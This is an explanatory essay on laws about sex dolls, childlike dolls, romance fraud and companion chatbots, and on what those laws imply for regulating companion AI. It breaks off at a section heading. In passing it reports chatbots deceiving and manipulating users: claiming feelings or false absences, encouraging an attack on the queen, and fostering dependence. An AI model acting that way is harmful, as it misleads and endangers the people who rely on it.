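# Existing laws on simulated intimacy and what they imply for regulating companion AI

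## What is simulated intimacy, and on what grounds can a law restrict it?

Simulated intimacy is the imitation of sexual, romantic or friendly closeness by an object, image, text, program or person. Examples include silicone sex dolls, computer-generated sexual images of children who do not exist, and fraudsters who feign romance on dating sites to get money. The most recent example is companion AI, a conversational system that sustains a friendly, romantic or sexual relationship with a user across many sessions, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Replika, an app that gives each user a persistent character to talk to, is a well-known case.

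Lawmakers passed laws on dolls, pictures and fraud before they turned to chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) counted around 100 chatbot bills introduced in US state legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law. Courts and researchers have already had a chance to examine the reasons behind the older laws. Whether those reasons also apply to a conversation with a machine depends first on what the machine does.

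### Companion AI and its users

Programs that invite affection are decades old. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, drew social reactions from its users, and the Tamagotchi of the 1990s repeatedly prompted its owners for attention. Branch argues in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen’s Friend* that their fixed scripts kept the stakes low for most users. Current companions, built on large language models, can bring up a personal detail from months ago, adjust their style to the user's mood and keep up an unscripted conversation.

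Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, define companion chatbots as conversational agents for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona. They also observe that people increasingly use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT for company. A definition that looked only at marketing would miss those users, which is why the one above turns on the relationship. (US statutes mostly use the term "companion chatbot", and each draws the boundary in its own place.)

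Estimates of how many people use AI this way vary widely, mainly because the surveys ask about different things. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults from its standing panel. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, 2026). Three months later, an online YouGov survey screened 4,031 adult internet users for any "emotional or social" use of AI, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) puts the share at 27%. That category is broad, and 45% of the people in it described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. Only 9% of them had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 2% of all the internet users screened.

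The figures for teenagers have the same problem. Politicians and journalists tend to repeat that 72% of US teenagers have used an AI companion at least once, a figure from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for it in spring 2025, about two thirds of them from a probability-based panel, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*. But Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted that the survey's definition of a companion included ChatGPT and Claude as well as dedicated apps. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 US teenagers that autumn what they had used chatbots for, and 16% named casual conversation and 12% emotional support or advice. These lower figures are the better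 guide to personal use because they don't depend on what a teenager thinks a "digital friend" is. The share may be higher internationally. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion in a Gallup online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

### Dolls, pictures, scammers and chatbots compared

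Three differences between these simulations matter for the law.

| Simulation | Does it deceive a real person? | Does it depict a real person? | Does it answer back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex doll | No; the buyer knows what it is | Usually not, though a maker can copy someone's face or body | No, unless the maker builds in a chatbot |
| Computer-generated picture of an invented child | Not normally, though a viewer may take it for a photograph | No; the answer changes if the creator starts from a real child's photograph | No |
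| Romance scammer | Yes | Often, through stolen photographs | Yes |
| Companion chatbot | Rarely about being a machine; possibly about having feelings | Only if the character copies someone | Yes |

The last column explains much of the recent alarm. A chatbot, like a scammer but unlike a doll, can talk someone into staying up until four in the morning, paying for an upgrade or distrusting a parent. Fraser and colleagues compare companion AI with catfishing, in which someone uses a false identity to draw another person into an online relationship. But the two differ in whether the person is deceived. A catfisher's victim believes in a person who does not exist, whereas chatbot users, according to the research they review, typically know that no real person is there and become attached anyway.

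Some products are also starting to fit more than one row, as manufacturers put conversational software into dolls. Demand looks modest so far. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* reports that in a YouGov survey of 9,912 people, 17% would consider an "AI intimacy doll" and 59% would not.

### Four grounds for a restriction

User harm is harm to the person who uses the simulation, such as dependence, manipulation, self-harm or loss of money. Lawmakers most often cite the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot on Character.AI. Fraser and colleagues treat such deaths as warnings that reveal a plausible mechanism of harm, but say the deaths do not establish general causation.

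Third-party harm falls on someone who does not use the simulation, such as a woman whose face a user has copied onto a character, or the victim of a user's violence. Branch gives the example of a 21-year-old man who broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen after a Replika chatbot had encouraged him.

Symbolic harm is the alleged wrong in what a simulation expresses or endorses, apart from any injury to an identifiable person. For example, someone may object to a childlike sex doll (a doll for sexual use that resembles a person under 18) because they believe it endorses the sexual use of children, which they consider wrong even if the doll's owner never goes near a child. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can cause this kind of harm.

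Deception is a separate ground for restriction because it can be wrong even when the victim loses nothing. It also undermines consent, because a person who agrees under a false belief has not agreed to what is really happening. Users can have false beliefs about what a chatbot is or what it feels. Branch describes companions that explain a late reply by claiming to have been away, or apologise for nagging and say it was because they missed the user. Somebody who knows that the messages come from software might still half believe these claims.

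The four grounds require different kinds of evidence. Clinical studies and crime figures are relevant to harm to users and third parties. Proving deception requires showing what someone believed and why. No experiment could settle a claim of symbolic harm, so such a claim is hard both to refute and to defend before a sceptical judge.

### Harm, paternalism and morality

Political philosophers have long argued over which reasons entitle a state to use force against its citizens, and they usually start from the harm principle in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, a society may exercise power over one of its members against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Preventing harm to third parties easily satisfies the principle, and so does preventing fraud, since the fraudster injures someone else.

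Harm to users is harder to judge under Mill's harm principle. The principle plainly rules out punishing people, for their own good, for talking to a chatbot. But most chatbot laws bind the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available, and an operator who injures a user harms someone else. The operator could argue that the user accepted the risk. Mill discussed a similar case, the keeper of a gambling-house, who profits from folly that mainly harms the gamblers themselves, and he placed it on the boundary between two principles. He was more certain that the state could require sellers to label poison, because he thought no buyer could wish not to know that a product was poisonous.

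Paternalism is the restriction of people's liberty for their own benefit. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not voluntary because the person is ignorant, deceived or under some compulsion. Hard paternalism overrides the informed choice of a competent adult. A law requiring a chatbot to identify itself as a machine is at most soft paternalism, while a law forbidding an adult who knows it is a machine from having a romance with it, purely for the adult's own protection, is hard paternalism.

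Paternalistic laws are easier to justify for children. Mill confined his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and US law similarly treats young people as less mature. Branch cites *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the Supreme Court prohibited executing people for crimes they committed as minors, partly because adolescents lack maturity. He also cites research showing that the brain continues to develop into the mid-twenties. That evidence supports caution but doesn't show where to set the age limit. Taken alone, it would justify protecting 23-year-olds, yet the main US statute on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, a limit that Branch attributes partly to political compromise. Age is also not the only source of vulnerability. Fraser and colleagues prefer to see vulnerability as changing with illness, isolation and access to support, so an adult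 in crisis may need more protection than a contented 17-year-old.

Legal moralism is the view that the law may forbid conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms no one. The judge Patrick Devlin gave its best-known modern defence in a 1959 lecture. He was replying to a British government committee under John Wolfenden, which in 1957 had recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, on the ground that some private morality is none of the law's business. Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together as much as its government does, and that a society may defend its morality by law just as it defends itself against subversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes his conclusion that nobody could fix "theoretical limits to the power of the State" in matters of morals. Devlin did accept practical limits, however.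 The encyclopedia explains that he thought lawmakers had to balance competing values case by case, and that an act's immorality would often be insufficient reason to punish it.

In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin. Hart agreed that no society survives without some common morality, such as rules against violence and theft, but argued that this does not make every part of the present moral code essential. He found no evidence that tolerance of unusual private sexual conduct had ever brought a society down. Devlin seemed to treat any change in a society's morals as the destruction of that society. *Law and morality* (Simmonds, 1998) records a reply from later moralists that conduct that harms nobody today may erode moral standards and cause diffuse harm in the long run. This reply turns the moral argument into a prediction that needs evidence.

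Feinberg also distinguished harm from offence, which matters for private conduct. Harm is a wrongful setback to a person's interests. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or shame, that someone else wrongfully causes. Feinberg allowed the criminal law to prevent serious offence, but only after weighing how intense it is and how easily people can avoid it against the value of the conduct. His example was a bus passenger who has to sit through a series of revolting acts and cannot easily get off. Merely knowing that a neighbour owns a sex doll is different. Feinberg thought such bare knowledge could not justify punishing the neighbour, and that people who wanted punishment anyway were relying on legal moralism.

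### Crimes, lawsuits and duties on operators

A legislature with a good reason to act still has to choose what kind of law to use. Criminal law is the harshest because the state prosecutes and can imprison people, though it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The laws on dolls and images are mostly criminal, and they often apply to owners as well as sellers.

Under civil liability, an injured person sues for compensation and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. Many statutes leave enforcement to a public authority, but some let victims sue, which is called a private right of action. Existing law may also help regulate companion AI. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero's proposal to treat AI software as a product, so that users could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. It also describes Clare Huntington's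 approach, which starts from family law, where judges already intervene in relationships to deal with abuse, neglect and unequal power.

The remaining option is to impose duties on operators before anyone gets hurt. Fraser and colleagues sort these duties into "locks and blocks" that keep out certain users or content, measures aimed at unhealthy relationships, and procedures that make a company assess risks and account for them. A regulator can fine an operator for breaking such a duty even if no user has been injured.

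### How courts test a restriction

In the United States the main obstacle to many of these laws is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Obscenity falls outside that protection. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), sexual material is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
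2. The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Ordinary pornography often passes this test and keeps its protection. Nearly all affectionate talk, even when it is manipulative, also keeps its protection because it isn't sexual enough to fail the test.

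When a law restricts protected speech, judges choose a level of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny generally applies if the law singles out speech for its subject or message. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would do so, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny generally applies to rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers. The government then needs only an important interest and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that burdens neither speech nor another fundamental right needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The choice of test therefore often decides the case. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is also disputed.

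European courts use proportionality to judge whether a restriction on rights is justified. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10, and lets a state interfere with either if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. German and EU courts use the fullest version of the test, under which a measure must be capable of achieving its aim, no milder measure may work equally well, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. Articles 8 and 10 both list the protection of morals as a legitimate aim, so a European government can openly offer a moral reason, and it may get some latitude. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a publisher's conviction over a handbook for schoolchildren that had a chapter on sex. The court reasoned that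 Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what morals in their own countries required.

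## Can a state ban sex dolls for adults on moral grounds?

*Handyside* concerned a book for schoolchildren. A moral reason is harder to defend when the state wants to stop an adult from using something alone at home. Courts in Europe, the United States and South Korea have ruled on bans of this kind, and governments lost most of the cases, though some for reasons other than the user's privacy.

### British customs and the inflatable dolls

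Customs officers at a British airport seized several shipments of inflatable sex dolls and other erotic articles that a company called Conegate had imported from West Germany. They acted under an 1876 law against importing anything indecent or obscene. Hansard's *HL Deb 03 June 1986* records Lord Denning, a retired judge, later reading some of the product names to the House of Lords, including "Love Love Dolls", "Miss World Specials" and "Sexy Vacuum Flasks". Conegate argued that the seizure broke the rules on free trade within what is now the European Union. The English High Court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and is separate from the human rights court that decided *Handyside*.

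In *Regina v Maurice Donald Henn and John Frederick Ernest Darby* (1979), a case about two men caught bringing pornography into Britain, the European Court of Justice accepted that each member state may set the requirements of public morality by its own scale of values. This precedent worked against Conegate, which argued that an import ban becomes arbitrary discrimination if people can lawfully trade in the same goods inside the country.

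The European Court of Justice's *Conegate Limited v HM Customs & Excise* (1986) accepted this argument. The judges left it to Britain to decide whether the dolls were indecent, but held that a state cannot ban imports of goods as offensive unless it also penalises the same goods at home or takes other serious and effective measures against them. British law let anyone manufacture the dolls and restricted their sale without banning it. Sellers could not post them or display them in public, and some districts allowed only licensed shops to sell them to adults.

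Britain pointed out that Scotland and the Isle of Man had stricter rules, and that no British firm was making comparable dolls. Neither point persuaded the judges. They said that a state with several legal systems need not ban the goods in every one of them, but its rules as a whole must in substance prohibit making and selling them. The lack of British manufacturers did not matter because nothing stopped a firm from starting to make the dolls.

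The test requires equal treatment, so a government can pass it by being equally strict at home. Britain could have kept the dolls out by outlawing them domestically, and Lord Nugent of Guildford urged ministers to consider legislation against their manufacture. Lord Young answered for the government that British law classed the dolls as indecent rather than obscene and allowed their sale. In July 1986 a Treasury minister announced that customs would apply domestic standards to all imports, including those from outside the European Community (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 July 1986*). The rule matters politically because a government has to impose its moral standard on its own voters and businesses before it can impose it on foreigners.

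Equal treatment did not have to be exact, though. In *R v Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate, ex parte Noncyp Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 1988), the London bookshop Gay's the Word wanted to argue that books seized on their way from the Netherlands had literary or artistic merit, a defence available to British publishers prosecuted for obscenity. A magistrate and then the Divisional Court refused to allow it against a customs seizure.

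### Texas, Alabama and the right to sexual privacy

US courts have asked whether morality is a good enough reason for a ban at all. In the leading case, *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas ban on sex between people of the same sex. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. The court reads this as protecting some private choices from the state. It overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) and adopted the view of a dissent in that case that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral "is not a sufficient reason for upholding a law prohibiting the practice". The court added that the case did not involve minors, people who might be injured or coerced, public conduct or prostitution.

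Two federal appeals courts then considered what this meant for sex toys. Neither case was about dolls, but the laws at issue both covered any device designed or marketed mainly for stimulating the genitals, and the Texas definition named artificial vaginas.

Alabama prohibited the sale of sexual devices. Residents could still own them, use them and give them away, and the law exempted sales for medical and some other purposes. Users and sellers sued with the backing of the American Civil Liberties Union. The trial judge struck the law down twice, and the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed both decisions. In its 2004 ruling, *Sherri Williams v Attorney General of Alabama*, the majority held that *Lawrence* had not created a fundamental right to sexual privacy, so strict scrutiny did not apply. Judge Rosemary Barkett dissented, arguing that *Lawrence*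 did protect such a right and that it covered the use of sexual devices.

That left only the rational-connection test, and the Eleventh Circuit (2007) held that protecting public morality was still a legitimate purpose. It read *Lawrence* as ruling out moral reasons only for laws against conduct that is both private and non-commercial. The judges reasoned that selling is a public act, whether in a shopping mall or at a sales party in someone's living room. They declined to endorse the law's wisdom and left it to the democratic process to correct foolish legislation.

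The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the opposite answer in *Reliable Consultants v. Abbott* (2008), usually cited as *Reliable Consultants v. Earle*. Texas went further than Alabama by making it a crime even to lend or give someone a device, with up to two years in jail. Like Alabama, it did not punish use or possession. Two retailers challenged the law, one with four shops and the other selling by mail order.

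Texas argued that shops could not rely on their customers' rights. The majority disagreed, because the Supreme Court had let sellers of contraceptives do exactly that, and had treated a ban on buying a product as a burden on using it. Someone who may lawfully use a device but cannot lawfully obtain one has lost most of the freedom in question. The judges then went through the state's reasons:

- **Morality.** Texas wanted to discourage "autonomous sex" and sexual pleasure unconnected with procreation. After *Lawrence*, the majority held, this could not justify interfering with private intimacy, although morality might still support other laws.
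- **Children.** Protecting them is a compelling interest, but Texas offered no rational connection between that interest and a ban on selling devices to adults.
- **Unwilling adults.** Nobody buys a sexual device without deciding to go and buy one.
- **Commercial sex.** Selling a device for use at home is not prostitution, any more than selling contraceptives is. The state also has other reasons to prohibit prostitution, such as preventing injury and coercion.

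Judge Rhesa Barksdale dissented on the sales ban, reasoning, as the Eleventh Circuit had, that the law regulated commerce and not private conduct.

The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about the effect on users. A state that bans sales but not use can serve its moral purpose mainly by making use less common, so it is hard to call the ban a rule about commerce alone. In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit itself equated restricting purchase with restricting use, though in 2007 it limited that remark to how judges should define the right at stake. The Eleventh Circuit has the stronger argument about precedent, because *Lawrence* never called sexual privacy a fundamental right and left open what a state may do about commerce.

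The Supreme Court declined to hear the Alabama case. The full Fifth Circuit refused to reconsider the Texas one, though a dissent called that ruling an "unwarranted extension of *Lawrence*". *Lawrence* may also be less secure than it was. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should also reconsider *Lawrence*, but the majority said its decision cast no doubt on precedents unrelated to abortion.

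### South Korea's long argument with its customs office

In 2017 South Korean customs confiscated a life-size silicone sex doll. No statute mentioned sex dolls, so officials relied on a general clause against goods that harm public morals. Jung (2019), in *Top court lifts ban on import of life-size sex dolls*, reports that a Seoul district court sided with the officials because such dolls would "degrade human beings' dignity". The appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that the state should interfere as little as possible in such private matters, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2019.

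After the ruling, customs officials cleared dolls for the company that had won but kept blocking other importers' dolls, according to The Korea Times' *Court ruling rekindles debate on morality of sex dolls* (2021). Those importers had to bring their own lawsuits, and one won in the Seoul Administrative Court in January 2021. DW's *South Korea* (2022) reports that the customs service did not formally allow full-body adult dolls into the country until December 2022. It kept its ban on childlike ones.

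In 2026, the Supreme Court ended a dispute over three dolls that an importer had declared in March 2020. It again ruled for the importer, and this time it spelled out what officials must do. According to the Financial News' *Supreme Court* (2026), customs may stop a doll because of its appearance only if it shows sexual body parts so blatantly that it seriously undermines human dignity, or if it realistically imitates a child under 16. Resembling a human being is not enough. Officials may also stop a doll because of how someone will use it, but they must first investigate who will use it, where and for what purpose, and find specific grounds for concern. For this second ground, the judges had in mind dolls used outside private spaces.

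Korean judges accepted that harm to dignity, a form of symbolic harm, could justify a ban, but they set a threshold that an ordinary adult doll does not meet. Their reasoning protects the user more directly than *Conegate* does, because Britain could have complied with *Conegate* by banning the dolls at home as well, whereas a broader Korean ban would only have intruded further into private life.

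### Houston's rule about premises

In 2018 a Canadian company, KinkySDollS, planned to open a shop in Houston where customers could try out a doll before buying it. News reports called it the first "robot brothel" in the United States. That October the city council amended its ordinance on sexually oriented businesses to ban sexual activity with humanlike devices on their premises. Shops could still sell dolls, and residents could still own them and use them at home.

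Houston therefore avoided the question that had divided the appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, had stressed that its own case concerned private homes, not public sex. Rules on where a business may operate are easier to defend in Europe too. In *Quietlynn Limited and Brian James Richards v Southend Borough Council* (1990), the European Court of Justice allowed a British rule that only licensed sex shops could sell certain lawful articles.

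### Erotic chatbots for adults

These cases make a purely moral ban on erotic chatbots for adults doubtful, but they don't rule one out everywhere. A court that followed *Reliable Consultants* would require some reason besides moral disapproval. A court that followed *Williams* could accept disapproval as an answer to a privacy claim, but the operator would also have a free speech defence, because a chatbot produces words. In the EU, a government that blocked a foreign erotic chatbot while allowing a domestic company to offer the same thing would face much the same problem as Britain did in *Conegate*. Different treaty rules apply to services, but the European Court of Justice has required consistency there too, for example in *Gambelli* (2003), which concerned Italian restrictions on betting. *Conegate* would not help an operator who objected that the state allowed dolls but banned chatbots,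 since these are different products.

The comparison between an erotic chatbot and a doll is weakest on ownership. Someone who buys a doll takes it home, and the seller has no further involvement. A chatbot subscription is more like the Houston showroom in that the company keeps the product and lets customers use it. But subscribers use the chatbot at home, so the usual reasons for regulating sexual premises, such as hygiene and the effect on the neighbourhood, do not apply.

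A state also can't ban the supply of erotic chatbots without ending most use of them. The Eleventh Circuit noted that the Alabama plaintiffs still had their devices and were still using them, but chatbot users would lose access as soon as companies complied with a ban. That strengthens the Fifth Circuit's argument about the burden on users. The Eleventh Circuit's argument also fits chatbots, because every conversation is part of a commercial service. The exception is a model that a person has downloaded and runs on their own computer, which is legally much closer to a doll kept at home.

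A doll keeps no record, but a companion AI that remembers its user has to store what the user has told it, and an employee, a hacker or a court order could expose those conversations. The privacy interest that protected buyers in Texas and South Korea from the state is therefore also a reason to restrain the company. A law could limit how long the company keeps sexual conversations, who may read them and whether it may sell them, without judging whether they are immoral. The company can also change the product after the user has grown attached to it. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and, after protests, restored it the next month for people who had joined before the change.

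*Lawrence* leaves room for laws that protect minors or prevent coercion and injury, so an age check for erotic chat is much easier to defend legally than a ban for everyone. Major providers differ over whether to offer such a mode. In July 2025, xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion with a sexual mode, to its Grok app. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, September 2026) reported that the plan had been postponed several times and had no launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version without romantic language or implied feelings. Company policy, rather than a law on morals, is what keeps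 adults from having erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

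## Why do some countries ban childlike sex dolls?

South Korean customs officials began admitting adult sex dolls in 2022 but continued to block childlike ones, and several other countries make the same distinction. No treaty requires them to. *Exploring different national approaches to prohibiting childlike sex dolls* (Loibl, van der Aa and colleagues, 2023) points out that the international agreements against child pornography do not readily cover dolls. Australia, Germany and Denmark therefore passed laws specifically about dolls, while Norway and the United Kingdom applied laws they already had.

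### What the laws forbid

Penalties differ greatly between countries. Sending a childlike doll by post in England can bring twelve months in prison, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Sex Dolls*, while owning one in Australia can bring fifteen years, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Possession of Child-Like Sex Dolls etc*.

| Jurisdiction | Conduct | Maximum prison term | What makes a doll childlike |
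|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Importing | 7 years | The jury's judgement of its appearance |
| England and Wales | Selling or distributing | 5 years | The same |
| England and Wales | Posting | 12 months | The same |
| Australia (federal law) | Possessing | 15 years | Resemblance to a person who is, or appears to be, under 18, or to part of that person's body |
| Germany | Making or selling | 5 years | Being a physical replica of a child under 14, or of part of a child's body |
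| Germany | Buying or possessing | 3 years | The same |

English prosecutors rely on the 1876 customs law under which officers seized Conegate's inflatable dolls. Britain conceded in that case that adult dolls were not obscene, but the CPS does not think that applies to childlike ones. Prosecutors ask whether the maker intended the doll for sexual use, whether it is plainly childlike, and whether it is obscene, meaning that it tends to deprave and corrupt. The jury decides from the doll alone. Neither side may call an expert on its apparent age, and the prosecution may not use illegal images from the defendant's computer to show that the doll is obscene.

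Under the guidance, a doll is childlike if it "unquestionably embodies childlike features". The law firm Kingsley Napley called this definition circular in *Sex Dolls* (2019) and complained that the guidance did not even specify whether prosecutors should consider size and proportions. The criticism is fair, although a list of measurements would show manufacturers how to make dolls that fall just outside the definition.

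Simple possession is not a crime in England and Wales, which makes importers harder to convict. Prosecutors have to prove that the buyer knew the import was prohibited, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells them to start by assuming that the buyer may not have known. They look for signs that the buyer knew, such as warnings on the seller's website or unusual packaging.

The UK Parliament may soon close this gap. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, introduced the *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026), under which making, selling or owning such a doll would carry up to five years in prison. The government backed the bill in September 2026 in *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls*. A Commons committee considered it on 21 October, and it was still in the Commons in early November.

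Before Australia made possessing these dolls a federal crime in 2019, a Sydney judge had similarly ruled that a doll could count as child abuse material under New South Wales law. The owner was sentenced in 2016 to two years and three months in prison. Under the federal offence, courts no longer have to stretch the meaning of older laws, because it covers a "doll or other object" that a reasonable person would think was likely intended for simulating intercourse. South Australia's law also covers part of a doll. A speaker in the Parliament of South Australia (2025) explained that this stops sellers from evading the ban by shipping dolls in pieces.

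Germany and Australia both ban childlike sex dolls, but their laws define a child differently. The German offence, section 184l of the Criminal Code, took effect in July 2021. German criminal law defines a child as someone under 14, so owning a doll that unmistakably resembles a 15-year-old can be legal in Germany and a serious crime in Australia.

A few U.S. states, including Florida and Tennessee, ban childlike sex dolls. In May 2025, a Texas Senate committee voted 6–0 for the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1443* (2025), which would make it a crime to promote or possess an obscene, anatomically correct "doll, mannequin, or robot" with a child's features. In June 2018, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots (CREEPER) Act, which would have banned importing and transporting the dolls. The U.S. Senate did not pass it, and members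 of Congress have since introduced new versions.

France used a law about images against childlike dolls because it had no specific offence for them. In November 2025 its consumer-protection authority reported the online retailer Shein to prosecutors over dolls on its website, citing the ban on distributing pornographic representations of minors, which carries up to seven years in prison when the distribution is online. Shein stopped selling sex dolls of any kind. The government also asked a Paris court to suspend the whole site for three months. In December the court refused because it found the measure disproportionate, but it ordered Shein to introduce age checks before selling adult products again.

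### The reasons legislators gave

Legislators have mostly defended these bans as a way to protect real children. The British safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, said the new offence would let police seize the dolls and prosecute everyone involved in the trade. In announcing it, the government presented the offence as a way to stop abusers before they harm a child. When South Australia's attorney-general, Vickie Chapman, introduced the *Criminal Law Consolidation (Child-Like Sex Dolls Prohibition) Amendment Bill* (2019), she called the dolls part of the child exploitation material industry.

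The CREEPER Act contained the longest list of dangers. According to its findings, owners of the dolls also tend to possess child pornography, abusers use obscene material to groom children (win their trust and lower their resistance before abusing them), dolls normalise sex between adults and minors, and buyers can have a doll made to resemble a particular child. Brown and Shelling remarked in *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* (2019), a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, that Congress did not appear to have empirical evidence for any of its claims about the dolls.

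Some supporters also object to the dolls in themselves. Lynn Perry, chief executive of the children's charity Barnardo's, said that such products "have no place in our society" and that the British bill "sends a clear message". This is a claim of symbolic harm, whereas the other reasons are predictions about behaviour that research could in principle test.

### Do dolls lead to abuse?

Brown and Shelling wrote their review in consultation with Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which wanted to know whether using a doll makes someone more likely to abuse a child. They found almost no studies of dolls, described the evidence as very weak, and called escalation from dolls to abuse "currently unproven". The government introduced its bill in February 2019, a month before the review appeared.

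Without direct evidence, Brown and Shelling had to argue by analogy. Some people who view illegal images of children move on to more extreme ones, and people generally respond more strongly to physical things than to virtual ones, so some of these viewers might move on to a doll. This is a plausible account of how someone might come to want a doll, but it doesn't show that owning one makes them more likely to abuse a real child.

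Research on illegal images does not settle that next step either. Brown and Shelling report that official records typically show fewer than 7% of image offenders later committing a contact offence, meaning the physical abuse of a child. *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (Danaher, 2019) cites research in which about 30% of people convicted of possessing such images had also committed contact abuse. The lower figure counts only later offences. Both figures probably miss many crimes, since much child abuse is never reported to the police, and neither shows that the images caused the abuse. Both also concern pictures rather than dolls, and most of those pictures record the abuse of a real child.

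British customs cases suggest a different argument, that owning a doll is a warning sign of other offences even if the doll has no effect on its owner. Chatterjee's *Child sex dolls and robots* (2019) reports that border officials intercepted 123 dolls in just over a year and that prosecutors charged seven people with importing them. Six of the seven also faced allegations involving child pornography, and one importer had more than 34,000 indecent images. But seven is a small fraction of 123, and prosecutors may have been more likely to charge importers who also had images. The Crown Prosecution Service now tells them to count such images in favour of prosecution. The charged cases therefore cannot show how often doll owners in general commit other offences.

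Danaher reports that an anonymous reviewer objected to the warning-sign argument. Even if every burglar had a tattoo, the reviewer argued, it would be absurd to make tattoos a crime. Danaher replies that dolls and abuse are obviously connected by a sexual interest in children, while tattoos and burglary have no such connection. That connection explains why police would want to search the home of someone who had ordered a doll, but it is a much weaker reason to imprison that person if they found nothing else there.

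There is even less evidence on grooming. In a 2014 Australian case, an abuser encouraged a child to have sex with an inflatable adult doll, but Brown and Shelling found no case in which anyone had used a childlike doll for grooming. They thought a childlike one might serve an abuser better. A law against grooming with any object would cover both kinds of doll without making ownership a crime.

The CPS is more cautious about escalation than ministers. It calls the evidence inconclusive and forbids prosecutors from assuming that a doll encourages or discourages offending. It also quotes the Court of Appeal's remark in *R v Dobson* (2017) that public policy may be different for people who only use dolls "for their own private sexual pleasure". Chatterjee notes that the trial court had given Dobson two years for importing a doll resembling a child of four to six, and eight months for making and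 possessing indecent images of children. If the sentences were meant to reflect harm to real children, the sentence for the images should have been the longer one.

### What doll owners report

Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley, psychologists at Nottingham Trent University, have since surveyed 85 owners of childlike dolls and 120 non-owners anonymously online. According to a briefing from the university, they recruited through doll forums and through peer-support forums for people attracted to children. The survey asked about sexual attitudes, emotional wellbeing, personality and thoughts about offending.

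The results were mixed, and both supporters and opponents of a ban could cite some of them. Owners reported less preoccupation with sex than non-owners and less arousal at descriptions of hypothetical abuse. But they also reported more sexually objectifying behaviour, and they expected to enjoy sexual contact with a child more than non-owners did.

The comparison is still valuable because most non-owners came from the same kind of population, whereas a comparison with the general public would mainly have measured the effect of being attracted to children. But respondents took the survey only once. If owners are less preoccupied with sex, the doll may have reduced that preoccupation, or less preoccupied people may be more likely to buy dolls. Owners also have a strong interest in persuading legislators that dolls are harmless, and even an anonymous respondent may be afraid to admit to a crime.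 People who avoid these forums did not take part, and they may include the most dangerous people.

Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss asked doll users, some of whom had childlike dolls, how their sexual behaviour had changed since they started using a doll. Users generally reported that their other sexual behaviour had decreased. This comes closer to the question that matters because it concerns change over time, but it relies on users' memories and their own explanations for the change. The study had no measurements from before the purchase and no comparison with similar people without dolls over the same years.

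### Could a doll replace a victim?

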